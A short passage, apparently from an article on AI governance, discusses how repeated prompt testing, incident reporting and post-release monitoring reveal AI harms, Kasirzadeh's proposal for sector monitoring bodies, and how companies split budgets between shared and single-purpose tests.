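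Repeated testing with slightly different prompts, incident reporting and monitoring after release can also reveal both kinds of problem. Kasirzadeh suggests having several bodies monitor different sectors and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems. But some tests work for only one kind of problem. Counting the male doctors in a model's output, for example, can't show whether the model would help someone grow a virus. So a company that invests in shared methods still has to divide the rest of its budget between these single-purpose tests.
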